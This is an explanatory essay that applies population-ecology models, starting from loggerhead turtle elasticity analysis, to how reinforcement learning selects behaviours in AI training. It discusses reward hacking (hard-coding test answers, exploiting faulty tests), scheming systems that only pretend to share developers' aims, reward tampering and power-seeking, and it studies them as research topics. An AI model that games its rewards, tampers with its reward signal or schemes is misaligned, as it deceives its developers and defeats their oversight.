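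The forecasts were much less reliable. Crouse and colleagues took their numbers from an earlier table with 54 ages, which gave a decline of only 2.8% a year, enough to halve the population in about 24 years. Condensing the table into seven stages cut that to 12. They also assumed that females first breed at 22. In the model, breeding three years earlier would almost have stopped the decline, and other researchers thought females might first breed as late as 30.

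This uncertainty matters most for the claim that protecting eggs could never be enough, which depends on the forecast. If turtles started breeding at 19, the population would be close to stable and better egg survival could make it grow. The claim that large juveniles matter more depends less on the forecast, and some evidence from outside the model supported it. On some beaches, people had protected nests for 20 or even 30 years without the expected increase in nesting females, although late breeding might partly explain this.

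One available lever, the turtle excluder device, acted on the right stage. It fits into a shrimp trawl and lets turtles escape, which almost eliminates drowning in the net. Researchers believed that trawls killed more juvenile and adult turtles in the region than anything else, and most of the dead or dying turtles that washed up in North Carolina were about the size of large juveniles. Crouse and colleagues modelled the devices by raising survival to 80% for large juveniles and subadults and to 85% for adults. The modelled population then grew by 6% a year, and it still grew by 2% when they also halved first-year survival. The weakest step between the ranking and the recommendation was the assumed survival rates, because nobody had yet measured how much the devices would raise survival at each size.

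Later models mostly support this ranking. *Predicting the Impact of Turtle Excluder Devices on Loggerhead Sea Turtle Populations* (Crowder, Crouse and colleagues, 1994) used five stages instead of seven and again found that population growth depended more on survival within a stage than on reproduction. *Hidden demographic impacts of fishing* (Roast, 2023) modeled the loggerheads of Boa Vista, an island in Cape Verde, and found that hatcheries reduced the risk of extinction but could not by themselves make the population grow.

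It is harder to say how much the advice helped real turtles. *Structured demography*, an ecology textbook chapter, partly credits research like that of Crouse and colleagues for the species now being listed as vulnerable rather than in a worse category. But people mostly count turtles at their nests, and a juvenile saved from a trawl may not nest for ten years or more. Nest counts can also mislead. On Boa Vista they rose between 2013 and 2021, but Roast's model suggests a temporary increase in the ocean's food supply may have hidden a long-term decline.

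### When some parameters can move further than others

After the turtle study, conservationists often calculated elasticities for a threatened species and recommended action on whichever rate had the highest elasticity. Mills, Doak and Wisdom (1999), in *Reliability of Conservation Actions Based on Elasticity Analysis of Matrix Models*, warned that this can go wrong when some rates can change much more than others. They invented a species with two stages, juvenile and adult, whose numbers shrink by 19% a year, and gave each rate a natural range. The last column below comes from setting each rate in their matrix, one at a time, to the best value in its range.

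| Rate | Elasticity | Current value and best value | Yearly growth factor at best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult survival | 0.395 | 0.5 → 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Juvenile survival | 0.359 | 0.3 → 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Young produced per adult | 0.245 | 4 → 6 | 0.90 |
| Years spent as a juvenile | −0.226 | 7 → 3.5 | 0.96 |

The juvenile period has the smallest elasticity in absolute value, but shortening it as far as possible helps most. Juvenile survival drops from second place to last because it has little room to improve. Since every factor in the last column is below 1, no single change would save the species.

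Mills and colleagues then tested elasticities on published data for prairie chickens, desert tortoises and killer whales. When they changed the tortoises' rates by the same 20%, elasticities predicted the effect on growth quite well. When they instead moved pairs of rates to the highest or lowest values in the field data, the predictions for tortoises had the wrong sign in 15% of cases, so that a population expected to grow would shrink, or the reverse. Multiplying each elasticity by the percentage change in its rate made the predictions considerably better, but some still had the wrong sign.

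The order of the elasticities can change too. In the invented species, the elasticity of juvenile survival exceeds that of adult survival once the juvenile period falls below about five and a half years. A successful intervention could therefore change which intervention should come next. Mills and colleagues thought such reversals might be uncommon but were worth checking for, because acting on the wrong rate could have such serious consequences.

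This criticism hardly weakens the comparison between turtle eggs and large juveniles, because survival was almost the same in the two stages (67.5% and 67.6%), so both had about the same room to improve in principle. It matters more for a developer who wants to reduce cheating in a coding model. If the reward gap has twice the elasticity of the starting share, but she can lower the gap by only a tenth and the starting share by half, she should probably begin with the starting share.

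Mills, Doak and Wisdom (2001) replied to critics in *Elasticity Analysis for Conservation Decision Making*, stressing that they objected only to how the mathematics was used, not to the mathematics itself. They preferred to simulate many combinations of realistic values and see which rates accounted for most of the variation in growth. That requires reliable estimates of how much each rate can change, which conservationists almost never have for threatened species. An AI developer can get such estimates more easily, because she can try a lever in a small training run and measure how much the parameter changes.

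## Modelling training as competition between behaviours

The malaria and turtle models both follow a population whose members survive and reproduce at certain rates. A modeller can describe training in much the same way, with behaviours in place of animals. Each behaviour's share of the rollouts grows or shrinks during training depending on how much reward the behaviour earns. The simplest version of this model has one task, a fixed list of behaviours and a fixed average reward for each.

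### From rewards to shares

Each behaviour i has an adjustable number sᵢ, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into shares that are all positive and add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Language models use the same function to turn numbers, called logits, into probabilities for the next piece of text. In the simplified model, training changes only the logits.

If behaviour i earns an average reward of rᵢ, the average over all rollouts is r̄ = Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ. Reinforcement learning tries to increase r̄, so it moves each logit in proportion to that logit's effect on r̄. A small increase in sᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other share pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Multiplying each change by the matching reward and adding them up gives

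dsᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

This is the softmax policy-gradient rule. Here t is the amount of training, in units that depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. A behaviour's logit rises if the behaviour earns more reward than the average. The factor pᵢ appears because a rare behaviour occurs in few of the rollouts the system learns from.

Now suppose there are only two behaviours, cheating with share p and honest work with share 1 − p, and let D be the reward gap. Cheating earns (1 − p)D more than the average, and honest work earns pD less. Their logits therefore move at the rates p(1 − p)D and −p(1 − p)D. The difference between the two logits is the log-odds of cheating, ln(p/(1 − p)), so

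d/dt ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2p(1 − p)D

(Some papers give cheating a logit and honest work none. The 2 then disappears, which only changes the units of t.)

In the coding story, cheating starts at a 5% share and has a reward gap of 0.4, so its log-odds grow at a rate of 0.038. At 50% they would grow at 0.2, about five times as fast. The rise from 5% to 50% takes 31 units of training, almost half of them between 5% and 10%.

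Cheating is also slow to decline once it has spread. Suppose the developer then repairs the tests, so that honest work earns 0.4 more than cheating. Bringing cheating down to 50% takes 31 units of time if it had reached 95%, but 135 if it had reached 99%. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows the same problem in a coin-matching game where the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterwards. By the time the opponent switches, a player that learns by the softmax rule hardly ever chooses tails, so it adapts slowly. If this model is right, the developer has a reason to repair her tests early.

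### The replicator equation

Evolutionary biologists have long used a similar equation for types of organism that reproduce at different rates:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

This is the replicator equation, with rᵢ as the fitness of type i. It looks almost identical to the softmax rule, but the left-hand side is the change in the share, not in the logit. For two behaviours, it gives

d/dt ln(p/(1 − p)) = D

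The log-odds now grow at a constant rate, no matter how rare cheating is. In the coding story, the odds of cheating start at 1 to 19 and grow by about 49% with every unit of training.

The replicator equation also describes a real training method, natural policy gradient. Ordinary policy gradient limits how far each update moves the logits, while the natural version limits how far it moves the shares. The logit of a rare behaviour can move a long way without changing the shares much, so the natural version moves it further. This exactly cancels the factor pᵢ. The choice between the two equations matters because they can rank levers differently.

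*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives both kinds of equation for GRPO, a common method for training language models on tasks with checkable answers. GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the average for rollouts on the same task, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards. The basic method gives a version of the softmax rule, and adding a penalty on changes to the policy's probabilities gives the replicator equation. The division matters little in the coding story because the overall pass rate stays between about 40% and 80%, which keeps the standard deviation between 0.4 and 0.5.

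Under either equation, the sign of the reward gap determines which of two behaviours wins if training goes on long enough. The size of the gap and the starting share affect only how long that takes. Rad and colleagues reach this conclusion for unreliable checkers. If the checker passes correct work more often than incorrect work, its mistakes only slow learning, but if it passes incorrect work more often, incorrect work takes over. They tested this by training a small language model to write Python while deliberately corrupting its rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell as their simplified model predicted.

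Cheating spreads in the coding story because the tests pass 80% of cheating rollouts and only 40% of honest ones. Lowering the pass rate for cheating to 50% would slow the spread, and lowering it to 30% would reverse it. Cleaning the initial data could only delay the spread, although a long enough delay may be all a developer needs.

The same mathematics can describe competition between training recipes. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) applies it to a population of trained language models. Developers copy and alter these models' weights, data and training recipes and pass them on to later models, and the more successful models leave more descendants. The paper explicitly does not extend this evolutionary account to learning within a single training run, where no whole model reproduces. However, the equations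 above don't require reproduction, because they follow from how policy gradient changes the logits.

### When two behaviours earn the same reward

Geodesic works on preparing language models before reinforcement learning so that good tendencies survive it. In July 2026, it published *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, which uses the softmax rule to study how much the starting point matters.

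In the first case that Geodesic considers, two behaviours earn the same reward and a third earns less. The third could be failing the task, and the other two could be different ways of succeeding that the reward does not distinguish. Let A and B be the two successful behaviours, both with reward r. Subtracting one softmax rule from the other gives

d/dt ln(p_A/p_B) = (p_A − p_B)(r − r̄)

As long as some rollouts fail, r̄ is below r, so the more common of A and B keeps pulling further ahead of the other. This is Geodesic's rich-get-richer effect. It stops only when no rollouts fail, because then neither behaviour earns more than the average reward.

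The effect can be large. Suppose 12% of rollouts start with behaviour A, 8% with behaviour B, and 80% fail. By the time failures have dropped to 1%, A has about 88.5% of the rollouts and B about 10.5%, so a ratio of 3 to 2 has become more than 8 to 1. The difference in reward between success and failure affects how fast this happens, but not these figures. The outcome depends on the starting shares, so a developer who wants B to become dominant has to change them before training or reward B more than A.

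But the replicator equation removes the effect. As Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, A and B have the same reward, so their shares grow by the same percentage and the ratio stays at 3 to 2. Published models of GRPO also disagree about this. In *Rate or Fate?*, the most common kind of correct solution wins. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), GRPO preserves the ratios between correct solutions, though random variation between batches can still change them.

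Experiments have not clearly settled the matter. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *G2RPO*, trained two language models on mathematics problems with GRPO and grouped their correct solutions by similarity. The average number of kinds of correct solution fell from 2.35 to 1.97 in the smaller model and from 3.36 to 1.45 in the larger one, while both models became more accurate. A rich-get-richer effect would reduce variety, but so could random drift. To tell them apart, one would have to check whether the kinds of solution that were most common at the start usually came to dominate.

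### Faithful work against a cheat that always works

Geodesic's second case is closer to the coding story. An AI system can do a task faithfully, cheat or fail. It can complete only 80% of the tasks faithfully, while the cheat always works, so the average reward is 0.8 for faithful work, 1 for cheating and 0 for failing. Cheating takes over if it starts out as common as faithful work, but if it starts out rare enough, the system learns faithful work first.

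The softmax rule explains why. Faithful work gains on cheating whenever

p_F(0.8 − r̄) > p_C(1 − r̄)

where p_F and p_C are the shares of faithful work and cheating. Early in training nearly every rollout fails, so r̄ is close to zero, and faithful work gains if it is at least 1.25 times as common as cheating. As the system improves, r̄ approaches 0.8 and the advantage of faithful work over the average disappears. Cheating still earns about 0.2 more than the average, so it eventually wins from any starting point where its share is above zero.

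Cheating can take a very long time to overtake faithful work, though. Suppose 90% of rollouts fail at first, 9% are faithful and 1% cheat. In a numerical solution of the equations, faithful work reaches 96% after about 36 units of training, but cheating doesn't overtake it until about 1,800 units, roughly fifty times as long. The change is also abrupt, since cheating is still at only about 4% of rollouts 70 units before that point.

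The three parameters that matter here are the starting share of cheating, how much more reward it earns than faithful work, and the length of training. A developer who stops after 100 units could reasonably rely on a good starting point. If she later extends the run because the system is doing so well, the same starting point may no longer protect her, and the low rate of cheating she has observed would give her little warning. Making the system more capable would also help, since faithful work could then earn nearly as much as cheating, but representing this effect requires a model in which the success rate of faithful work can change.

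### Early luck

The equations so far use each behaviour's exact share and average reward, but an actual update is based on only one batch. Geodesic therefore also simulated training with random batches, replacing each behaviour's share in the update with the fraction of sampled rollouts that showed it.

In one set of simulations, the two equally rewarded behaviours started out equally common. Under the exact equation, they would stay that way. With sampling, one of them usually appears a little more often in the first few batches. The updates then make it more likely, so it appears more often in later batches too. Runs that started from the same point can therefore end up with very different behaviour. The results varied less with larger batches and a lower learning rate.

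Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, found the same thing in a small simulation of GRPO with three correct answers. The answers started with equal shares, and the system settled on an arbitrary one. They also point out that a behaviour is likely to be missing from a batch of K rollouts if its share is well below 1/K. For example, with 16 rollouts on a task, a cheat with a 1% share is absent about 85% of the time.

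Sampling in small batches makes a low starting share of cheating a less reliable protection than the exact equation suggests. In Geodesic's simulations of faithful work and cheating, some starting points led to faithful work under the exact equation but occasionally led to cheating when the batches were small, because the system happened to sample the cheat early and then learned it. Chance can also help the developer if the cheat doesn't appear for a while. On average, the sampled updates point in the same direction as the exact ones, so sampling mostly widens the range of outcomes.

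Batch size and learning rate are therefore also settings that can change the outcome. Rad and colleagues compare the effect of sampling to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. They calculate that a typical fluctuation shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts per task, so quadrupling the rollouts would halve the fluctuations. The learning rate matters because it determines how strongly the system reacts to one lucky draw. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) examines how quickly an algorithm would become certain of an action if it sampled nothing else. Algorithms that commit too quickly to inferior actions can't be relied on to find the best one.

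Geodesic also raises the possibility of repeating the first few steps of training several times and continuing only from a run that has started well. The exact equation can't represent this option because it gives the same result every time, so a developer who used it to rank her options would overlook this one.

### Reasoning that looks the same in training

In Geodesic's third model, the competition is between patterns of reasoning rather than actions. Ineffective reasoning usually fails the task. Aligned reasoning, such as a real intention to help the user, usually completes it both in training and out of distribution. Misaligned reasoning, such as an intention to get a high reward, completes the task just as often in training but usually fails out of distribution.

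A pattern of reasoning has no reward of its own, but it leads to each action with a certain probability, so its effective reward is

r_c = Σₐ P(a | c) rₐ

where P(a | c) is the probability that reasoning pattern c leads to action a in training, and rₐ is the reward for that action. Aligned and misaligned reasoning have the same probabilities in training, so they have the same effective reward. The mathematics is then identical to the case of two equally rewarded behaviours, and whichever pattern starts out commoner gains on the other.

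Geodesic ran the model three times with the same initial success rate but different splits between aligned and misaligned reasoning. Success in training rose along exactly the same curve in all three runs, but only the run that began with more aligned than misaligned reasoning did well out of distribution. As with the game-playing agent and its coin, the difference did not show up in the rewards.

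The parameter that matters here is the starting split between the two kinds of successful reasoning. Improving the overall success rate before reinforcement learning wouldn't help unless it also changed that split. Repairing the tests wouldn't help either, because the misaligned reasoning produces solutions that pass them legitimately. Barzdukas and colleagues built small language models in which reinforcement learning selects between policies in a similar way.

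The result depends on the two rewards being exactly equal. Geodesic suggests that a scheming system, one that only pretends to share its developers' aims, might earn reward slightly less reliably than a system that really shares them. Aligned reasoning could then win even from a much smaller starting share. If misaligned reasoning earned slightly more reward instead, perhaps because it is quicker to exploit a faulty test, training would eventually favour it.

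### What the model leaves out

In all of these cases, the behaviours never change. A system that does faithful work 80% of the time at the start is no better at that work by the end, although most training is meant to make systems better at tasks. New behaviours can't appear either, because in both equations a behaviour that starts with a share of zero stays at zero. Rad and colleagues take this as a real limit on reinforcement learning, which in their model can strengthen solutions the system already finds but cannot create new ones. It is less clear that this limit holds for long tasks, where a system might combine familiar steps into a new method.

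Each behaviour also has its own logit, and other behaviours' rewards affect it only through the average reward. In a neural network, all behaviours depend on the same weights, so practising one can make a similar one more likely. The simplified model also has only one task, so it cannot represent training in many environments that reward different things.

Geodesic asks how much its results depend on the softmax function and on having only three behaviours. It suggests that with a different function, the starting point might have a stronger effect, and training might even settle permanently on a behaviour that does not earn the most reward. It describes the models as aids to intuition that "definitely aren't proof that we'll see these same effects in LLMs" (large language models).

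One proposed experiment would directly test how a habit's starting share affects whether it spreads. Researchers would teach several copies of a language model a harmless habit that has no effect on reward, such as calling software bugs "goblins" in their reasoning. Each copy would start with the habit in a different fraction of its rollouts, and the researchers would measure how common it was in each copy after reinforcement learning. If the softmax rule is roughly right, the habit should spread in the copies where it started out in most of the successful rollouts and decline in the others. The replicator equation instead predicts that the habit's share of successful rollouts would stay about the same in every copy.

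## Adding many training environments

Developers usually train a language model on many kinds of task at once. Each kind of task, together with the procedure that scores it, is a training environment. Geodesic lists extending its toy model to many tasks as an open problem. A few months earlier, *Physics of RL* had proposed a toy model with many tasks. Its main hypothesis, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, comes from that model.

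A system can do well without any concept of reward. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good action for every situation in every environment. But actions memorised in one environment help little in the next, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards might help in all of them. The toy model treats these as two competing ways of earning reward, both of which can improve with practice.

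### The equations

In environment i, a rollout is reward-seeking with probability pᵢ, called the propensity. Reward-seeking rollouts earn an average reward of uᵢ, the reward-seeking skill. All other rollouts earn vᵢ on average, which *Physics of RL* calls the local skill because it consists of habits that may work only in that environment. The expected reward is

Rᵢ = pᵢuᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)vᵢ

The difference uᵢ − vᵢ is the skill gap. It is the reward gap for reward-seeking, except that it now changes during training as the two skills improve.

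All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. The model represents each by a number that can take any value, z for the propensity and x and y for the two skills, and converts it with the sigmoid function σ(w) = 1/(1 + exp(−w)). So p = σ(z), u = σ(x) and v = σ(y). A simple way to turn the model's assumptions into equations is to let training move z, x and y in proportion to their effect on the expected reward, as policy gradient would. For a single environment, this gives

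dz/dt = α_z p(1 − p)(u − v)

dx/dt = α_x p u(1 − u)

dy/dt = α_y (1 − p) v(1 − v)

The first equation is the softmax rule for two behaviours. The other two, which are new, make each skill improve in proportion to the share of rollouts that use it, and more slowly as the skill nears 100%. The three α's are learnabilities, which set how quickly each quantity responds to training.

With several environments, learning in one also changes behaviour in the others:

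dzᵢ/dt = Σⱼ C_z(i, j) α_z pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)(uⱼ − vⱼ)

Here C_z(i, j) is the transfer of the reward-seeking habit from environment j to environment i. It equals 1 when i and j are the same environment and is presumably smaller otherwise, especially if the two are very different. The skills follow similar sums with their own transfers, C_x and C_y. The system trains in all the environments in parallel. The post also describes experiments with a sequence of increasingly hard environments, where the conclusions seemed qualitatively the same.

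These equations don't let practice at one skill improve the other. That seems unrealistic for a neural network, since a system that learns to program better will presumably program better whether or not it is thinking about the grader. *Physics of RL* suggests a slightly better version in which reward-seeking rollouts benefit from improvements in local skill, but not the reverse. This would make reward-seeking more likely to win than the simpler model predicts. Transfer in the other direction would make it less likely to win, because the local skill would catch up sooner.

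### Winning in a single environment

The post assumes that reward-seeking is rare at the start, since there would be little to explain if it were already common. It then finds two ways for reward-seeking to win in one environment. Either it has a head start in skill and the local skill improves slowly, or it has no head start but its skill improves so fast that it soon pulls ahead.

A rough calculation shows how demanding the first route is. While p is small, the first equation implies that 1/p falls at the rate α_z(u − v). If reward-seeking starts in 1% of rollouts, 1/p starts at 100. It must fall nearly to zero before the local skill catches up, because after that the gap is negative and reward-seeking declines. The total fall is α_z times the area between the two skill curves up to the moment they meet. Let H be that area when α_y is 1. A faster-learning local skill shrinks the area in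 proportion, so reward-seeking wins roughly when

p₀ · H · α_z/α_y > 1

where p₀ is the starting share. Suppose reward-seeking rollouts pass 80% of the time at first and others pass 40%, the same figures as for cheating and honest work in the coding story. Then H is about 1.4. With a starting share of 1%, the habit would have to be about 71 times as learnable as the local skill. If the two are equally learnable, local skill wins easily, despite starting 40 percentage points behind.

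The second route is about as hard. If both skills start at the same level and 99% of rollouts practise the local one, the reward-seeking skill has to be more than 99 times as learnable to improve faster. One commenter welcomed learnability as a new concept, because an earlier account of how training selects motivations had not considered that some might be selected for improving their reward faster than others. The commenter suggested that thinking explicitly about the grader might help a system discover good strategies, but also found the reverse quite plausible, since a motivation specific to one kind of task might bring the best strategies for it to mind more readily.

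### Many identical environments

Next, the post considers N environments with the same starting values and the same transfer between every pair. Let c_z be the transfer of the reward-seeking habit between two different environments, and c_y the transfer of local skill. By symmetry, every environment behaves alike, and the equations are those of a single environment with larger learnabilities:

α_z becomes α_z[1 + (N − 1)c_z]

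α_y becomes α_y[1 + (N − 1)c_y]

and similarly for the reward-seeking skill. Adding environments therefore has the same effect as raising the learning rate of whatever transfers. If everything transfers equally well, all three learnabilities grow by the same factor, so training goes faster but ends in the same place. Reward-seeking gains if the habit, or the skill that goes with it, transfers better than local skill does.

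The result holds even if the total amount of training stays the same. If a developer spreads a fixed number of rollouts over more environments, each local skill gets less practice while the shared habit gets as much as before. The ratio of the learnabilities is the same as if she had added rollouts. But she may have to train for much longer before the outcome settles, and the post assumes that training always continues until then.

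One commenter objected that the model includes no penalty for having a skill. If reward-seeking generalises very well, a network could get the same performance from one general skill as from hundreds of local ones, so with a penalty it should settle on reward-seeking however rare that was at first. But if reward-seeking only works on top of a good local skill, much as a student who studies the examiner still has to know the subject, it may not be worth learning at all. A penalty could therefore either favour or disfavour reward-seeking, and in both cases the starting share of reward-seeking would probably matter less.

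### Critical diversity

*Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. Substituting the larger learnabilities into the rough condition above gives a score,

S = p₀ · H · (α_z/α_y) · [1 + (N − 1)c_z] / [1 + (N − 1)c_y]

and reward-seeking wins when S is greater than about 1. The next table keeps the pass rates of 80% and 40%, sets the learnabilities equal, and sets c_z to 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, the reward-seeking skill doesn't transfer. The entries are approximate numbers of environments.

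| Starting share | No transfer of local skill | c_y = 0.0005 | c_y = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 140 | 150 | 480 |
| 0.1% | 1,400 | 4,900 | Never |
| 0.01% | 14,000 | Never | Never |

In the first column, reward-seeking needs ten times as many environments when it starts out ten times rarer. On a graph with logarithmic axes, these points lie almost exactly on a straight line. *Physics of RL* reports nearly straight lines, which it calls toy scaling laws, when reward-seeking transfers well and local skill hardly transfers. If these laws held for real systems, a low starting share of reward-seeking would protect a developer only up to a certain number of environments.

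The other columns show how much this depends on local skill not transferring. As N grows, the last fraction in the score can never exceed c_z/c_y. With c_y at 0.005 the limit is 100, so a system that starts at 0.1% never becomes a reward-seeker, however many environments the developer adds. Allowing the reward-seeking skill to transfer as well would lower the thresholds, but reward-seeking would still not take over if it started out rare enough. The post's prediction that in most cases some large enough number of environments will tip the system into reward-seeking is a reasonable guess if local skill really is local, but not if a small part of it is general competence.

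The straight line also depends on the softmax rule. If reward-seeking spread according to the replicator equation instead, starting out rare would slow it much less, and the critical diversity would depend on the logarithm of the starting share. Making reward-seeking a hundred times rarer would then only double or triple the number of environments needed.

### Which parameter matters most

Suppose a developer wants less reward-seeking, and her system starts with a share of 1%, c_z of 0.5 and c_y of 0.005. The score is 0.48 with 100 environments, so local skill wins, but it rises to 1.18 with 1,000, and reward-seeking wins. The table below gives the factor by which each change multiplies the score. A smaller factor is better for her.

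| Change | With 100 environments | With 1,000 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the initial skill gap | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Halve the starting share | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Halve the transfer of the habit | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Halve the number of environments | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Double the transfer of local skill | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The skill gap comes first because a smaller gap both slows the spread of reward-seeking and leaves the local skill with less catching up to do. In the table, the developer halves the gap by raising the initial local skill from 40% to 60%. A developer might do this by teaching the system more honest programming before reinforcement learning.

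The starting share and the transfer of the habit matter almost equally. The starting share may still be the better target if she can reduce it at least tenfold, since changing transfer that much is probably much harder.

The last two parameters swap ranks between the columns. With 100 environments, removing half of them is more useful than doubling the transfer of local skill. With 1,000, removing half changes little because the fraction in the score is already close to its limit. Yet going from one environment to 100 multiplies the score by 34. The number of environments may therefore explain why a system became a reward-seeker, even if halving it would do little for a developer who already trains on thousands. She is also unlikely to want fewer environments, because she probably added them to make the system more capable.

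### Environments that differ

Real environments aren't identical, so the post also simulates varied ones. Each environment is a point in an abstract space, and transfer between two environments depends on the distance between them. The habit and the two skills each have their own characteristic distance for transfer. Random draws determine each environment's learnabilities, starting propensity and initial skills, so reward-seeking can be useful in some environments and harmful in others.

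The simulations used up to 10,000 environments and three ways of scattering the points: an ordinary bell-shaped distribution in four dimensions, one with more extreme outliers, and a bell-shaped distribution in 100 dimensions. For each distribution, the author repeated the random draws many times and recorded the critical diversity, defined here as the number of environments at which the average propensity after training passed a set threshold.

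Reward-seeking still became more common as the number of environments grew, and a lower starting share still raised the critical diversity in much the same way. The slopes were similar for all three arrangements of points, but the author couldn't yet explain why.

The actual numbers of environments mean little, because the author rescaled the distances in each arrangement to make the critical diversities match at one starting share. The simulations also kept the assumptions that reward-seeking is an advantage on average and that it transfers no worse than local skill, and the pattern depends on both. The simulations therefore give evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on the environments being identical, but they don't test whether reward-seeking transfers as well as local skill.

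They also suggest a distinction between two kinds of diversity. A developer can add training environments or make the existing ones less alike. Adding environments gives a transferable habit more chances to grow, while making them less alike reduces transfer, including the transfer of reward-seeking. The hypothesis is mainly about adding environments, and making them less alike could counteract the effect it predicts.

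### What the two categories leave out

The model groups together all rollouts that aren't reward-seeking and usually assumes that what the system learns from them stays local. But many useful habits are general. A commenter gave the example of arithmetic, which presumably transfers very well and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Checking one's work or trying to understand what the user wants might be general too. Under the equations, training favours any habit that raises reward and transfers well, not just reward-seeking. The post says that much of the analysis could apply to other patterns, such as seeking power as a means to an end.

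This is probably the most serious gap for anyone using the model to decide what to change. If a wish to help the user transfers as well as reward-seeking does, adding environments would strengthen both, and the outcome would depend on which earned more reward and which was more common at the start. Modeling this would require a third category with its own propensity and skill. *Physics of RL* says that any one of its unrealistic assumptions is easy to relax, but that doing so makes the model more complicated.

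Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked in the post's comments what its author meant by reward-seeking. He imagined an AI system rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The system might seize control of its own reward signal, force the user to exercise, or give good advice. Byrnes asked whether the distinction was between the first outcome and the other two. The author replied that it was instead between taking actions that happen to earn reward and thinking about the grading process in order to score well. This doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones, since a reward-seeker could give good advice because it expected that advice to score well.

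Byrnes answered that this combined two separate questions: whether the system plans ahead, and whether it treats the grading process as fixed or as part of the world it can change. All four combinations are possible. For example, a system could tamper with its reward by accident, be reinforced for it, and gradually make a habit of it without ever planning to. Another could plan carefully to exploit a badly chosen reward but never consider changing how that reward is calculated.

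The objection matters for the model's parameters as well as its vocabulary. Careful planning might be useful in almost any environment, whereas a habit of tampering might depend on a weakness in one piece of software. If so, the two would differ in transfer and learnability, and modeling them as a single propensity would average over those differences.

A reward-seeker does not necessarily cheat, so a developer who watched only the rate of cheating could miss the point at which her system passed the critical diversity. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a system that notices it could hard-code the expected test answers, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and does the work properly instead.

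### From parameters to levers

*Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) uses the model to classify changes to training by what they alter. Some change the starting share, which represents the motivations a system tends to act on before reinforcement learning. Others change the behaviour a motivation produces, which would alter that motivation's skill, or how training reinforces motivations, which would alter learnabilities or transfer.

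Another kind of change keeps the high-reward behaviour but tries to give it a different motivation. Inoculation prompting, for example, is meant to make exploiting a faulty test count as following instructions, so that training reinforces obedience instead of reward-seeking. In the simplified model, this moves rollouts from one category to the other. But Puria warns that nobody can yet predict whether this will work. The system might keep seeking reward and learn to do so mainly in environments with certain features.

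Removing knowledge also affects several parameters at once. If a developer removes information about particular training environments from a system's earlier training data, the system will probably be less likely to recognise a chance to seek reward in those environments, and worse at seeking it. This lowers both the starting share and the reward-seeking skill, and both changes help.

Removing general knowledge about how graders work is riskier. Puria describes a possible failure, but doesn't call it the most likely one. Current systems tend to satisfy automated graders to the letter, but they seem to behave somewhat differently when they think a person will judge the work. A system that knew less about automated graders might not tell the two situations apart. It would still learn to follow the letter of the task, because that earns reward, but it might then do so for people too. In the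 model's terms, the developer would have reduced the starting share but accidentally increased transfer.

*Physics of RL* proposes testing its simplified model on small language models built for the purpose. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about the grader helps, fine-tune a language model until such reasoning is common enough to study, and train it on one environment at a time. They would check whether this reasoning spreads along an S-shaped curve, whether a larger skill gap makes it spread faster, and whether reward-seeking skill transfers better than local skill. Then they would train on several environments together to see whether reward-seeking could win from a lower starting share. The post says there is little point in analysing the simplified model much further until experiments support some of its features. Apollo Research has since introduced Trait Selection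 Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures on a trait directly.

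## Assuming the system gets as much reward as it can

The equations in the last two sections follow training step by step. In another family of models, the modeller assumes that training ends at whichever behaviour earns the most reward. She then only has to work out which behaviour that is, and doesn't need starting shares, learnabilities or batch sizes.

### The assumption and its consequences

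Let Π be the set of policies the system could have, and let J(π) be the average reward that policy π earns in training. The assumption is that the trained policy π* satisfies

J(π*) ≥ J(π) for every π in Π

This assumption means that in training the system acts as if it were maximising reward, whatever its motives and whether or not it has any concept of reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a strong version of the assumption, in which the system also knows exactly how its environment works.

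For two competing behaviours, the assumption amounts to letting training run forever, so all that matters is which behaviour earns more reward, not how much more. The model therefore treats each lever as either a complete success or a complete failure. In the coding story, lowering the pass rate for cheating from 80% to 50% counts as a failure because cheating still earns more reward than honest work. In a real, finite training run, that change would have slowed the spread of cheating to about a quarter of its speed, which might have been enough.

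### Turner's objection

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected to the common view that a system trained on reward will have reward as its goal. He argued that reward only determines which of the system's computations training strengthens. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at those moments are mostly about rubbish, so training strengthens them. The robot may later learn that the button changes its weights, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to seize the button. Pressing it might even change the robot so that it no longer tidies up.

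Turner also pointed out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but few people aim for it. The proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy typically require the learner to keep trying every action, which for a person would include taking every addictive drug.

The robot argument doesn't refute the as-if assumption, because a robot that cares only about rubbish can still get the highest possible score in training. The point about exploration is a stronger objection, because a system can't learn to exploit a fault it never comes across. Its final policy may therefore get much less than the maximum reward.

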